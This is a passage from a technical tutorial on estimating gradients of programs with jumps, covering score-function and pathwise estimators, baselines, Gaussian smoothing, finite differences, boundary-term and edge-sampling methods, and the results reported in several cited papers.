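| Total reward | 288 |
| Reward-to-go | 108 |
| Total reward minus its mean | 37.7 |
| Reward-to-go minus its mean | 12.2 |

In this example, the baseline lowers the variance more than reward-to-go does, and the two work well together. The baseline can also depend on the state, because the score of an action averages to zero in every state. Reinforcement learning programs often train a second model to predict the reward-to-go from the state and use its prediction as the baseline.

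### When the range of possible samples depends on θ

The estimator works when f has jumps, but not when the density does. Mohamed and colleagues give the example of f(x) = x with x uniform between 0 and θ. The mean is θ/2, so the true gradient is +1/2. Inside the interval, the density is 1/θ and the score is −1/θ, so the estimate is −x/θ, which averages −1/2.

Raising θ lowers the density across the existing interval and adds probability just beyond its upper end. The score accounts for only the first effect, because no sample drawn at the current θ can land beyond that end. The missing term is the product of the density at the endpoint, the value of f there and the speed at which the endpoint moves with θ, or (1/θ) × θ × 1 = 1. Adding it to −1/2 gives the correct derivative, 1/2. The pathwise estimator needs no such correction. With x = θU and U uniform between 0 and 1, the derivative is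 U, which averages 1/2.

Baselines also behave differently here. The average score is −1/θ rather than zero, so subtracting a constant from f changes the mean of the estimate. Subtracting f(θ) = θ gives the estimate 1 − x/θ, which has the correct mean of 1/2. This works because the adjusted function is zero at the moving endpoint, which makes the omitted boundary term zero.

A density that is positive everywhere avoids this bias, but the estimator can still have high variance if a small change in θ makes some very unlikely samples much more likely, because those rare samples have large scores.

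### Parameters inside the function

A threshold is often a parameter of the function itself. If a trial passes when X < θ and the distribution of X doesn't depend on θ, the score is 0, and so are the score-function and pathwise estimates. Peng, Fu and colleagues (2018) call such a θ a *structural* parameter, as opposed to a *distributional* one, in *A New Unbiased Stochastic Derivative Estimator for Discontinuous Sample Performances*.

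Rubinstein (1992), in *Sensitivity analysis of discrete event systems by the “push out” method*, solves the problem by changing variables to move θ out of the function and into the density. In the step example, the substitution is x = θ + ε.

*Generalizing the Generalized Likelihood Ratio Method Through a Push-Out Leibniz Integration Approach* (Ren and Fu, 2025) gives an example in which θ is both the rate of an exponential variable X and the threshold: the trial passes when X < θ. The probability of passing is 1 − exp(−θ²), so the true gradient is 2θ exp(−θ²). The ordinary score-function estimator accounts for the change in the rate but not the change in the threshold, so its estimates average exactly half the true gradient.

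Setting Y = X/θ fixes the threshold at 1. Y is exponential with rate θ², so the estimate is 2/θ − 2θY when Y < 1 and 0 otherwise, and it is unbiased.

The change of variable Z = X − θ also fixes the threshold, at 0, but the smallest possible value of Z is −θ, which depends on θ. The score term alone would therefore give a biased estimate, as it does for the uniform distribution. Ren and Fu also differentiate this lower limit, which adds a constant θ to the estimate. In their simulation at θ = 0.6, where the true gradient is 0.837, 2,500 runs gave 0.850 with a standard error of 0.026 using Y, and 0.849 with a standard error of 0.008 using Z. The added constant has no variance, so that part of the gradient does not need to be sampled.

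Pushing a parameter out of the objective and into the density generally requires an explicit inverse of the change of variables, but the *generalized likelihood ratio* method of Peng and colleagues does not need one. Suppose the outcome is φ(g(X; θ)), where φ may jump but g is smooth, and let q be the density of X. When X is a single random variable, the derivation has three steps.

1. Replace φ with a smooth approximation. By the chain rule, the derivative of φ(g) with respect to θ equals r(x) times its derivative with respect to x, where r = (∂g/∂θ)/(∂g/∂x).
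2. Integrate by parts over x. This moves the derivative from φ to the density.
3. Let the smooth approximation approach the original φ, which no longer needs differentiating.

If the density vanishes at the ends of its range, the resulting estimate is

φ(g(X; θ)) × [∂ log q/∂θ − r′(X) − r(X) (log q)′(X)],

where the primes denote derivatives with respect to x. For g = θ + σX with standard normal X, the ratio r is 1/σ and the bracket is X/σ, the familiar score. With several random variables, the inverse of a matrix of derivatives replaces the division by ∂g/∂x.

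Peng and colleagues tested the new estimator on an investor who borrows money, puts 40% of it in a bond and 40% in a risky asset, and wants to know how the bond share affects the probability of being able to repay. The probability density of the risky return at the repayment threshold is 0.533, and the threshold moves by 2.75 per unit of bond share, so the true gradient is about 1.465. A million runs of the estimator gave 1.46, with a standard error of 0.006. Finite differences, which compare results at two nearby bond shares, gave 3.49 when the shares differed by 0.1 and 1.62 when they differed by 0.01.

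The generalized likelihood ratio estimator did less well on a control chart, which raises an alarm when a measurement leaves set limits. The task was to estimate the gradient of the average time to an alarm with respect to the upper limit. The true value was 63.0. With 10,000 runs, the estimator had a standard error of 4.0. Two older estimators had standard errors of 1.3 and 0.6, but they required extra simulation.

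The method also requires extra terms when the density doesn't vanish at the ends of its range. If the random inputs depend on one another, estimating these terms can require extra simulations, whose number grows with the number of inputs. *Stochastic Derivative Estimation for Discontinuous Sample Performances* (Ren, Fu and L’Ecuyer, 2025) shows how to avoid this for many pass/fail conditions by treating the set of passing samples as a region that changes shape with θ.

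Suppose a trial passes when two numbers between 0 and 1 are both at most θ. The passing region is a square of side θ, and its points move outwards as θ rises. If the numbers are independent and uniform, the estimate of the derivative of the pass probability is 2/θ for a pass and 0 for a failure. The pass probability is θ², so the estimate averages 2θ, the correct derivative. For dependent inputs, Ren and colleagues derive a similar formula that requires only one simulation, but the user must first find a smooth description of the passing region.

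### Nearly deterministic policies

The score-function estimator gives no information about actions that the policy never samples, and its estimates are very noisy for actions that the policy rarely samples. Suppose a policy chooses action A with probability p = 0.999 and action B otherwise. The reward is 1 for A and 2 for B, so the derivative of the expected reward with respect to p is −1, and p should decrease.

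The estimate is about +1 when the policy chooses A, which has the wrong sign, and −2,000 when it chooses B. The average is correct, but a batch of 100 choices contains no B about 90% of the time, and the update then raises p. Subtracting a baseline of 1 makes the estimate 0 for A and −1,000 for B, so most batches leave p unchanged instead of raising it. The variance falls from 4,000 to 999, which is still large compared with a gradient of size 1.

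*Robust Analysis in Stochastic Simulation* (2015) shows that, for discrete distributions, the variance of the estimated gradient for an outcome with probability p is at most M²T(1 − p)/p, where M bounds the simulation's output and T is the number of random draws. For the single coin, with M = T = 1, the variance equals this bound.

Continuous policies have a similar difficulty. With σ = 0 there is no density and therefore no score. With a small σ, samples may never reach the jump. In the step example at θ = −1, reducing σ from 1 to 0.25 lowers the probability of passing from 16% to 0.003%, and the gradient from 0.242 to 0.0005. If σ is also trained, optimization can shrink it before θ reaches a good value.

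### Rare success

Success can be rare even when the policy is very random. A task that takes ten correct decisions in a row, each with probability one half, succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts. A batch of 64 attempts has a 94% chance (0.999⁶⁴) of containing no success. If failures earn 0 and there is no baseline, the estimated gradient for such a batch is exactly 0. The spread within the batch is also 0, so a hard problem looks the same as one with no gradient.

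The coin estimate has the same structure. At p = 0.001, it equals 1,000 on average once in 1,000 draws and 0 otherwise, so its mean is 1 and its variance is 999. Suh and colleagues use a variable with this distribution to illustrate *empirical bias*, in which small samples look biased because they usually miss the rare, large values that account for most of the mean. They were discussing pathwise estimates of very steep functions, but the same arithmetic applies here.

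Baselines can't supply information about which untried answer is right. Suppose a policy chooses uniformly among 1,000 answers, only one of which is right. With a positive baseline, each failure lowers the probability of the answer tried and raises that of every other answer, but it raises the right answer no more than the untried wrong ones. It takes about 3,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of at least one success.

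## Smoothing the objective

A score-function estimator needs a random quantity whose density depends on θ. A deterministic program has no such quantity, but its user can supply one by adding noise to the inputs. The objective then changes from f(θ) to

f_σ(θ) = E[f(θ + σε)] = ∫ f(x) p_σ(x − θ) dx,

where ε is standard normal and p_σ is the normal density with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. This integral is the *convolution* of f with p_σ. Each value of f_σ is a weighted average of f around θ, and with a single parameter about 95% of the weight lies within 2σ.

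Only the density contains θ, and its score is ε/σ, so the score-function formula gives

∇f_σ(θ) = E[f(θ + σε) × ε] / σ.

A program can therefore estimate the gradient from values of f alone.

The noise does not have to be normal. In *Generalizing Stochastic Smoothing for Differentiation and Gradient Estimation*, Petersen, Borgelt and colleagues (2024) replace the factor ε/σ with the derivative of −log μ, where μ is the density of the noise. They prove that μ may have kinks but not jumps. The Laplace density, which has a sharp peak at zero, qualifies and gives every sample a factor of the same size. Triangular noise also qualifies and never moves the input by more than a fixed distance, which could matter if each evaluation moves a real robot. Uniform noise does not qualify, because its density jumps at both ends. For example, smoothing a step with noise uniform between −h and h produces a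 ramp with a kink at each end.

### The noise that nobody wants to keep

The code for estimating the gradient of a smoothed objective can be identical to a score-function estimator for a problem that is already random. The difference is whether the noise stays after training. A robot policy that samples its actions may keep sampling them in use, but someone who smooths a deterministic program usually removes the noise and runs f(θ), which may behave differently from f_σ.

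How much this matters depends on the size and spacing of the jumps. Suppose f never differs by more than e from a smooth function φ of n variables, whose gradient changes by at most L per unit of distance. *Stochastic and Noisy Oracles in Smooth Continuous Optimization* proves that the gradient of f_σ is then within

Lσ√n + e/σ

of the gradient of φ. The first term grows with σ and the second shrinks.

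A staircase function illustrates the second term. Let f round x down to a multiple of 0.1. Its derivative is zero almost everywhere, although f stays close to the line φ(x) = x. With σ = 0.05, half the width of a stair, the slope of f_σ stays between 0.986 and 1.014. With σ = 0.01, it varies between almost 0 and about 4, because the smoothing is too narrow to blur the stairs together.

If the objective has a single large jump, any smooth approximation has an error e of at least half the jump's height, so the bound is not very informative when σ is small.

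### Mirrored samples

A common variant evaluates f at a pair of points on opposite sides of θ:

[f(θ + σε) − f(θ − σε)] × ε / (2σ).

Any constant in f cancels, as does a quadratic term around θ, so the estimator doesn't need a baseline for the constant. For the step at θ = 0, the estimate is |ε|/(2σ), the same as the one-sided estimator gives with a baseline of 1/2. Its variance is 0.091/σ².

But each mirrored estimate takes two evaluations. The average of two independent draws with a baseline of 1/2 has a variance of 0.045/σ², half that of the mirrored estimate. Without a baseline, the average has a variance of 0.170/σ². Mirroring is therefore worthwhile at a jump only if one lacks a good baseline.

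Petersen and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared variance-reduction methods on sorting and shortest-path programs. Mirroring helped plain random sampling, but not when they also subtracted the average of the other samples as a baseline. They got the best results by combining that baseline with stratified sampling, which divides the noise distribution into equally likely cells and draws one sample from each.

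Kreikemeyer and Andelfinger tested the formula with and without subtracting the baseline f(θ) on four simulation problems. Without the baseline, it needed orders of magnitude more samples to reach the same accuracy.

### The cost in dimension

Each evaluation returns one number, which is used to estimate the derivative with respect to every parameter. For a linear function f(x) = a·x of n variables, with f(θ) subtracted as the baseline, the estimate is (a·ε)ε. Its mean is a, the exact gradient, and its variance summed over the parameters is (n + 1)‖a‖². Averaging n + 1 draws reduces the typical error to the length of the gradient. Changing one parameter at a time takes n + 1 evaluations and gives the gradient of a linear function exactly.

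Parameters that do nothing still add noise. If f is a step in the first of 1,000 variables, the other 999 each contribute a variance of 0.25/σ² at θ = 0, even with a baseline of 1/2. The total is about 250/σ², against a squared gradient of 0.159/σ², so the noise matches the signal only after about 1,600 draws. An optimizer can still make progress with fewer draws per step, since errors partly cancel over many steps. (Evolution strategies, which perturb all the weights of a network at once, rely on this.)

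*Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (Balauca, Müller and colleagues, 2024) measured how the number of loss evaluations per training step affects the certified accuracy of a network with about 5,200 weights. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which software can prove that no small change to the image alters the classification. It started at 94.02%, and rose to 94.07% after 88 GPU-hours with 64 evaluations per step and to 94.50% after 1,192 GPU-hours with 1,024.

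One way to reduce the cost is to learn more from each run. Andelfinger and Cai do this for whole-number inputs, such as the length of a green light in seconds, with a method they call *dimensional peeking*:

1. The program perturbs every input by a normal draw rounded to a whole number.
2. Alongside each perturbed input it carries the nearby alternatives, changing one input at a time, through the same arithmetic.
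3. At each comparison it discards the alternatives that would have taken the other branch.
4. The remaining alternatives followed the same path, so the program has already computed their outputs. The estimator averages over them, using their known probabilities.

The average estimate stays the same. For the step function, all draws on one side of the jump now give the same estimate, so the variance comes only from the difference between the two sides. The measured variance fell by a factor of 1.2 at σ = 1 and 1.9 at σ = 8, and the factor approaches 2.14 as σ grows.

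On larger simulations, the variance fell by factors of up to 2.6 for a traffic model, 7.9 for hotel bookings and about 1.5 for a shop that sets prices and stock levels. At the setting used for optimization, each run took 9% to 28% longer. Optimization reached a given level of improvement about three times sooner on the hotel problem, and 75% of its improvement four times sooner on the shop problem. There was no benefit on the traffic problem, where the variance was already about a thousand times lower than on the other two, so noise was probably not limiting progress.

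### Finite differences smooth too

A central finite difference compares two runs on either side of θ:

[f(θ + h) − f(θ − h)] / (2h).

The central difference (f(θ + h) − f(θ − h)) / 2h is the exact derivative of the average of f over the interval from θ − h to θ + h, which is f smoothed by uniform noise. Moving the interval to the right adds f(θ + h) at one end and removes f(θ − h) at the other. With several parameters, the equivalent method compares values of f at points a distance h from θ in random directions, and it estimates the gradient of the average of f over a ball of radius h.

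If f is itself random, one has to decide whether the two runs share their random numbers. For the noisy step H(θ + ε) at θ = 0, where the true gradient is 0.399, the choice has a large effect:

| h | Mean of the estimate | Variance, shared noise | Variance, independent noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.341 | 0.054 | 0.067 |
| 0.1 | 0.398 | 1.83 | 12.4 |
| 0.01 | 0.399 | 19.8 | 1,250 |

With shared noise and small h, the two runs rarely give different results, and the variance of the central difference quotient is about 0.2/h, half that of the one-sided quotient. With independent noise, the results differ half the time however close the two parameter values are, and the variance is about 0.125/h².

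The best h depends on the number of runs. With shared noise, the mean squared error is lowest at h ≈ 0.66 for 100 pairs of runs and at h ≈ 0.26 for 10,000 pairs. More runs reduce the variance but not the bias, so with more runs it is better to use a narrower interval, which lowers the bias but raises the variance.

### A reward with a cliff

Smoothing can also move the optimum. Suppose the reward is x up to and including x = 1, and 0 beyond. A driver trying to park as close as possible to a cliff edge has roughly this objective. The best value is x = 1, with a reward of 1.

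The slope is 1 below the edge and 0 above it, so the pathwise gradient never points away from the edge. Starting from 0.52 with a step size of 0.1, gradient ascent reaches 0.92 in four steps and 1.02 in the fifth. There the reward and its derivative are both 0, so the parameter stops moving. Averaging the slopes over noise doesn't help, because an average of zeros and ones can't be negative. Balauca and colleagues give a mirror image of this example from a network with one neuron. The loss equals the weight w when w is positive and equals 1 otherwise, so gradient descent lowers w until it passes 0 and the loss jumps to 1.

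The smoothed reward includes the fall. Write a = (1 − θ)/σ for the distance to the edge in units of the noise. A sample lands below the edge with probability Φ(a), where the slope is 1. At the edge the reward drops by 1, and the density there is φ(a)/σ. The gradient is therefore

f_σ′(θ) = Φ(a) − φ(a)/σ,

which is zero where φ(a)/Φ(a) = σ. Solving this numerically gives:

| σ | Smoothed optimum | Chance of going over | Average reward with the noise |
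|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.831 | 4.5% | 0.784 |
| 0.01 | 0.973 | 0.33% | 0.970 |
| 0.001 | 0.997 | 0.03% | 0.996 |

The optimum retreats from the edge by 1.7σ in the first row and 2.7σ in the second.

Whether this retreat is an error depends on how much the car's stopping point varies in practice. If the standard deviation is 0.1, 0.831 is the right target. Aiming for 0.973 would then give an average reward of only 0.55, because the car would go over 39% of the time. If the car stops exactly where the driver chooses, aiming for 0.831 needlessly gives up 0.17 of reward. The same question arises for a planner that smooths a robot's contacts.

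Uncertainty about where the edge lies can also justify staying back from it. If a simulator puts the edge at 1 but the real one could be a little closer, some smoothing is sensible even for a deterministic system. The smoothing width σ should then reflect the size of that uncertainty, though in practice people often choose a value that makes the optimizer work.

### What happens as σ goes to zero

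The table suggests that the smoothed optimum converges to the true one. Ermoliev, Norkin and Wets proved a general result of this kind in *The Minimization of Semicontinuous Functions* (1995). They average f over noise whose range shrinks to zero, using densities called *mollifiers*. For maximization, f must be upper semicontinuous, so that at a jump it takes the highest value it approaches there. Each point must also be the limit of a sequence of points where f is continuous and along which f converges to its value at that point. Any point that the global maximizers of the smoothed functions approach as the noise shrinks is then a global maximizer of f.

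The cliff meets both conditions because the reward at x = 1 itself is 1. A function that equals 1 at a single point and 0 everywhere else fails the second condition because its maximum is at that point, but every smoothed version is zero everywhere.

Normal noise can be arbitrarily large, so f also must not grow too quickly far from θ. Balauca and colleagues show that such a growth condition makes the smoothed function infinitely differentiable for any fixed σ.

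The theorem concerns global maxima, but gradient ascent may stop at a local one. The theorem also does not guarantee that the smoothed function is close to f at the jump. The smoothed step equals 0.5 at θ = 0 for every σ, and its slope there grows without limit as σ approaches 0.

Small values of σ also make the search harder. Near the cliff's smoothed optimum, the second derivative is about −17 for σ = 0.1 and −272 for σ = 0.01. Gradient ascent with exact gradients is stable there only if the step size is below about 0.12 in the first case and 0.007 in the second.

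Sampling makes this worse. At the optimum for σ = 0.01, a sample that goes over the edge contributes about −290 to the gradient estimate (with f(θ) as the baseline), and the others contribute about +1 on average. Only one sample in 300 goes over, so 72% of batches of 100 contain no such sample and push θ towards the edge. With σ = 0.1, only 1% of batches contain none. A common compromise is to start with a large σ and reduce it during optimization, along with the step size.

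### Choosing σ in practice

Petersen and colleagues tested many combinations of σ and sample size on a route-finding task. A neural network takes a map from the game Warcraft and predicts a weight for crossing each cell of a 12 × 12 grid. A standard algorithm then finds the path with the lowest total weight. The network is trained only on the correct path, so the training signal has to pass through an algorithm whose derivative is zero wherever it exists.

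The best σ shrank as the number of samples grew, as it does for finite differences. With 100 samples per step, the method found the exact path on more than 90% of maps. With 10,000 samples and the best variance reduction, it reached 96.6%, compared with 95.8% for the best earlier method. Using so many samples was practical because finding a path takes little computation compared with running the network, but it would not be practical with a slow simulator.

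Balauca and colleagues needed smoothing for a different reason. Certified training minimizes an upper bound on the worst loss that a small change to the input could cause. A tight bound called DeepPoly approximates each neuron in one of two ways, and it can jump when a small change in the weights switches between them. A looser method, interval bounds, is continuous. With ordinary gradients the looser bound produced the better networks, which had puzzled researchers. On handwritten digits, the small network's certified accuracy was:

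| Gradient used in training | Interval bounds | DeepPoly |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.23% | 90.04% |
| Mirrored pairs of loss values | 87.02% | 91.53% |
| Ordinary gradients averaged over perturbed weights | 90.46% | 91.88% |

Smoothing reversed the ranking. In the last row, averaged gradients did slightly better than loss values, even though they leave out the boundary term, which accounts for the jumps, and loss values include it. Averaging must therefore have helped in some way other than accounting for the jumps, perhaps by steadying gradients that changed sharply from one point to the next.

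Dimension probably explains some of the difference between the last two rows. In a network of 1,100 weights, loss values gave 85.00% and averaged gradients 82.66%, both far above the 68.47% from ordinary gradients. In a network of 6,800 weights trained on colour photographs, averaged gradients did better than loss values, with 41.14% against 38.95%. For larger changes to the photographs, DeepPoly scored lower with both loss values (22.19%) and ordinary gradients (22.97%) than interval bounds did with ordinary gradients (25.72%).

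The same work shows that plots of the loss can be a poor guide to choosing σ. Along one direction in weight space, σ = 0.000001 left a bad local minimum in place, 0.00005 removed it, and 0.0005 made the loss almost flat. Yet training worked about equally well with values from 0.001 to 0.01.

### Smoothing the whole program or each branch

One can also replace each test in the program with a sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, instead of averaging whole runs. The program then follows both branches and uses the sigmoid's value to weight their results. This method needs no sampling, and ordinary automatic differentiation gives the gradient.

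For a single test, the two approaches can agree exactly. Averaging H(θ + σε) over normal noise ε gives Φ(θ/σ), which is a sigmoid, and averaging over logistic noise gives the logistic function.

They part ways when two tests depend on the same variable. Consider a program that pays 1 if x ≥ 0, and a further 3 if x ≥ 0 and x < 0. The second payment is impossible, so averaging the whole program with σ = 1 gives Φ(θ). Softening each test separately gives

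Φ(θ) + 3 × Φ(θ) × (1 − Φ(θ)),

because it multiplies the two weights as if the tests were independent. At θ = 0, it assigns a probability of 0.25 to an event that can't happen. At θ = 1, the gradient of the whole-program average is +0.242 and the gradient of the softened program is −0.254.

Few programmers write such a contradiction deliberately, but long simulations test related quantities repeatedly. Andelfinger and Cai say that the bias from softened branches is difficult to predict or control. Averaging whole runs has a clear meaning because the result is the expected output under a stated amount of input noise.

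*Smooth interpretation*, an older technique that Kreikemeyer and Andelfinger combined with automatic differentiation in 2023, approximates the whole-program average without sampling. It represents each variable by a mixture of normal distributions and follows both sides of every branch. To keep the calculation manageable, it treats the inputs to each operation as independent and leaves a variable's distribution unchanged after a test. In the example above, x would still have a normal distribution centred on θ after passing x ≥ 0, so the method would make the same error as the sigmoids.

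The number of paths can double at each branch, so the program has to merge or discard paths once it reaches a limit. This caused more trouble than the other approximations. Merging a path where a variable is 0 with one where it is 1 can produce a normal distribution centred on 0.5, a value the variable never takes. A small change in θ can also alter which paths the program merges, so the gradient jumps where it should be smooth and sometimes has the wrong sign.

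In experiments on a 2 × 2 grid of traffic lights, smooth interpretation was more accurate than any of the sampling methods. In an epidemic model with 102 parameters, the derivatives it computed were far too small and sometimes zero. With 400 traffic lights, it made no substantial progress, while smoothing by sampling worked well with 100 runs per step. Smooth interpretation matched the best sampling method when training a controller for an air conditioner, the only one of the four test problems where the program had useful derivatives without smoothing.

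Gradient methods weren't always the best choice. On the epidemic model, a genetic algorithm quickly found a solution that the best gradient method reached only at the end of its time limit.

### Smoothing without samples in DeGAS

*DeGAS* (Randone, Doz and colleagues, 2026) takes the sample-free approach further for random programs without loops. It also uses mixtures of normal distributions, but updates them after each test. When x passes the test x ≥ 0, it computes the mean and variance of the remaining values and replaces their distribution with a normal distribution that has the same mean and variance.

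This reduces the error in the example with two contradictory tests. At θ = 0 and σ = 1, the values that pass the first test have a mean of 0.798 and a standard deviation of 0.603. A normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation falls below zero with probability 0.093, so the estimated probability of passing both tests is 0.046 instead of 0.25, though the correct probability is 0.

DeGAS adds a little noise where a variable would otherwise have no spread, as after x := 0, or would be an exact linear function of other variables, as after y := x + 1. Tests on variables that would otherwise take only discrete values, such as x after x := 0, then need some slack, δ. If x has noise of standard deviation s, the test x ≥ 0 becomes x > −δ, which passes with probability Φ(δ/s). With δ = s, this probability would stay at 84% however small s became, although the original test always passes.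 Randone and colleagues prove that if δ goes to zero more slowly than s, the smoothed result converges to that of the normal-mixture approximation, but in their tests that approximation caused most of the error.

DeGAS was compared with two standard sampling-based methods, variational inference and Markov chain Monte Carlo, on 13 programs. Its parameter estimates had the lowest or joint-lowest error on nine of the 12 programs with known answers. On one of those nine, however, the average error was 69% of the true value. DeGAS did worst on programs with many nested branches. One took 318 seconds, compared with 3 for variational inference, and on another its average error was 169%.

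DeGAS showed its clearest advantage where a branch depended on a continuous random variable. In a small example of this kind, DeGAS converged, while the loss under variational inference kept oscillating. DeGAS also estimated the switching temperatures of a simulated thermostat from 100 recorded runs. Starting from guesses of 15 and 22, it reached 16.78 and 19.97, close to the true values of 17 and 20. For a gearbox with true shift points of 10 and 20, it moved from 8 and 12 to 8.69 and 19.24, which came close to the second shift point but covered only about a third of the distance to the first.

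In another test, DeGAS tuned a spring and damper so that a ball would bounce above a given height. The computed probability of success rose from 0.002 to 0.979, but the chosen damping coefficient was −3.87. A damper with a negative coefficient adds energy to the ball instead of removing it, so the search needed a constraint to keep the coefficient from going negative.

### Smoothing the program or the loss

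Many training problems pass a program's output to a loss function, and one can add the noise around either the program alone or the two together. Suppose a program passes when θ + σε ≥ 0, and the loss is the squared difference between its output and 0.7. Averaging the program first gives

(Φ(θ/σ) − 0.7)²,

which is lowest when the program passes 70% of the time. Averaging the loss gives

0.09 × Φ(θ/σ) + 0.49 × (1 − Φ(θ/σ)),

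which keeps falling as θ rises, because a pass is always closer to 0.7 than a failure is. The first version suits a target for the pass rate, and the second suits a penalty on each separate outcome.

Petersen and colleagues got better results from smoothing the program whenever they could use many samples. One of their tasks was to recover a camera's position from an image of a teapot. Smoothing the renderer produced blurred images to compare with the target, and this worked better than averaging the pixel errors of sharp images. The method requires a loss that accepts fractional outputs, and a program with many outputs needs a derivative for each of them. They smoothed the loss instead for simulated electron-microscope images of 400 × 400 pixels.

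## Estimating the effect of the jumps directly

Score-function and smoothing estimators account for jumps by using function values, but they also use those noisy values to estimate slopes that a differentiable program could compute exactly. The alternative is to keep the pathwise estimate for the slopes and estimate only the missing boundary term, which is the jump's size times the probability density there times the speed at which the jump moves as the parameter changes. How to estimate this term depends on whether the user can locate the jumps and whether they come from continuous noise or discrete random choices.

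### Sampling points on a known boundary

*Reparameterization Gradient for Non-differentiable Models* (Lee, Yu and Yang, 2018) adds the boundary term to variational inference. In its smallest example, a hidden number z has a standard normal distribution. A measurement is normal with standard deviation 1, and its mean is 5 if z is positive and −2 otherwise. The measurement is 0, which is much closer to −2 than to 5, so z is very probably negative. The task is to fit a normal distribution with mean θ and standard deviation 1 to the distribution of z given this measurement.

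The quantity to maximize drops by 10.5 as z crosses from negative to positive, and the gradient of its average is

−θ − 10.5 φ(θ).

The pathwise estimator returns only −θ on average, so it leads to θ = 0, where half of the fitted distribution is on the wrong side of zero. The correct optimum is θ = −1.45, where 93% of the distribution is below zero.

Estimating the boundary term by sampling requires points exactly on the boundary, which ordinary sampling never produces. If the boundary is flat, a program can sample all but one of the noise variables, then solve for the value of the last one that puts the point on the boundary.

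Suppose x₁ = θ₁ + ε₁ and x₂ = θ₂ + ε₂, with independent standard normal noise. A trial pays 3 + x₁ if x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1, and nothing otherwise. At θ = (0, 0), the boundary is the line ε₁ + ε₂ = 1, and one boundary sample takes four steps:

1. Draw ε₁, say 0.4.
2. Solve for the other variable: ε₂ = 1 − 0.4 = 0.6.
3. Compute the jump at that point, which is 3.4 − 0 = 3.4.
4. Multiply by the density of ε₂ at 0.6, which is 0.333, and by the speed of the boundary, which is 1 for either parameter. The result is 1.13.

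These samples average 0.769 over many draws. The pathwise part adds 0.240 to the θ₁ component, because the payment has slope 1 in x₁ and a trial passes 24% of the time. It adds nothing to the θ₂ component, so the full gradient is (1.009, 0.769).

A single boundary sample has a variance of 0.316. The score-function estimate for θ₂ has a variance of 3.87 without a baseline and 2.39 with the best constant baseline. A boundary sample requires computing the payment on both sides of the line, so a fairer comparison is with the average of two score-function draws, which still has a variance of about 1.20 with the best constant baseline.

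A program with L tests can divide the space of n noise variables into a number of regions that grows as fast as Lⁿ. Lee and colleagues avoid visiting each region by rewriting the boundary term as a sum over the L surfaces. Almost every point on a surface touches just two regions, so the method only has to compare those two. It covers programs that have no loops, a fixed number of random variables, and tests that are linear in those variables.

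Lee and colleagues tested this estimator on three models, drawing one surface at random for each estimate. The table compares its variance and running time with those of the score-function estimator, for runs with one sample per step and the smaller of two step sizes.

| Model | Tests in the program | Variance lower by a factor of | Time per step longer by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text messages per day | 37 | 36 | 5 |
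| Influenza deaths | 24 | 200 | 14 |
| Room temperature | 80 | 540,000 | 4 |

There is still a gain in every case after accounting for the extra time, though it shrinks to a factor of about 7 on the text-message model. On the influenza model, computing the pathwise gradient took most of the extra time, rather than the boundary samples. The boundary samples also added little variance on the text-message and influenza models.

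### Edges in an image

A rendered image has jumps wherever the edge of an object crosses a pixel. The pixel's colour is an average over its area, so it changes smoothly as the edge moves, but each sampled point is either inside the object or outside it. Differentiating the colour at those points gives zero.

*Edge sampling* estimates the missing derivative from random points on the edge. Suppose a pixel is a unit square, and a vertical edge separates an object of brightness 0.8 on the left from a background of brightness 0.3. Moving the edge to the right replaces a strip of background with object, so the pixel brightens by 0.5 per unit of movement. If another object hides 40% of the edge, the brightness difference across the edge at a random point is 0.5 with probability 0.6 and zero otherwise. The average difference is 0.3, which is the correct derivative.

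Graphics researchers first derived such gradients by hand for particular kinds of scene. *Systematically Differentiating Parametric Discontinuities* (Bangaru, Michel and colleagues, 2021) introduces Teg, a programming language whose compiler derives them automatically. The user writes the average as an integral instead of a loop over samples, and the compiler differentiates the integral before any sampling.

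To differentiate the integral of [x < t] over x from 0 to 1 with respect to t, where the bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, the compiler replaces the derivative of the bracket with a Dirac delta at x = t. It then integrates over x, which removes the delta and leaves 1 if t is between 0 and 1, and 0 otherwise. With two variables and a straight boundary, the compiler rotates the axes so that one is perpendicular to the boundary. Integrating along that axis removes the delta and leaves a one-dimensional integral along the boundary. For a triangle, the result is one such integral for each edge.

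The compiler can do this by itself only if the test is linear in the variables of integration. For other tests, the user must supply an invertible change of variables, such as from polar to Cartesian coordinates. Teg also restricts loops, and the derivative program can become much longer than the original as the number of jumps grows. *Distributions for Compositionally Differentiating Parametric Discontinuities* (2024) introduces a later language, Potto, that can compile parts of a program separately. *A𝛿* provides gradient rules for shaders, the small programs that colour pixels. Its developers found that adding random noise to a parameter at each pixel helps, because more pixels then register the jump.

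The effect of the jumps is harder to estimate in robot simulations. If a simulation checks ten possible contacts at each of 100 time steps, it runs 1,000 tests, and each test has its own surface in the space of the noise where its result changes. These surfaces are usually curved, and the later ones depend on the results of earlier tests. A program can search for a point on a surface by varying one noise variable while holding the others fixed, which moves along a line through the space. Halving an interval on that line 20 times locates a jump to within about a millionth of the interval's original length, but this takes 20 simulations, and the line may cross the surface several times or not at all.

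### Correcting the slopes with function values

A correction can also work without locating the jumps. In earlier work on simulators, *Augmenting differentiable physics with randomized smoothing* (2022) presents two alternative estimators, one that averages gradients over noise and one that uses only function values. Averaging gradients can help where the local gradient is zero but nearby gradients are not, though it still leaves out the boundary term.

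*Unbiased First-Order Randomized Smoothing for Differentiable Simulators* (Scheffler, Jallet, Schmid and Carpentier, 2026) combines the two. *A Tutorial on Complementarity-Based Contact Models for Robotics* (Beker, Geist and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as the usual gradients plus a residual computed from function values, which together give an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the objective smoothed with normal noise.

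A simple construction shows why this can work. Let g be an estimate of the average slope from one set of samples, and draw a fresh ε. The corrected estimate is

g + [f(θ + σε) − b − σ g·ε] × ε/σ,

where b is a baseline. The bracket is the residual, the part of the function's change that the slope fails to predict. The product f(θ + σε) × ε/σ averages to the gradient of f_σ, and the baseline term averages to zero. Because the average of (g·ε)ε is g, the last term in the bracket cancels the g in front. The estimate is therefore unbiased whatever g is, even if g leaves out every jump.

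Take f(x) = H(x) + 3x with θ = 0, σ = 1 and b = 1/2. The true gradient is 3.399.

| Estimator | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Pathwise | 3 | 0 |
| Function values only | 3.399 | 20.5 |
| Corrected, with g = 3 | 3.399 | 0.091 |

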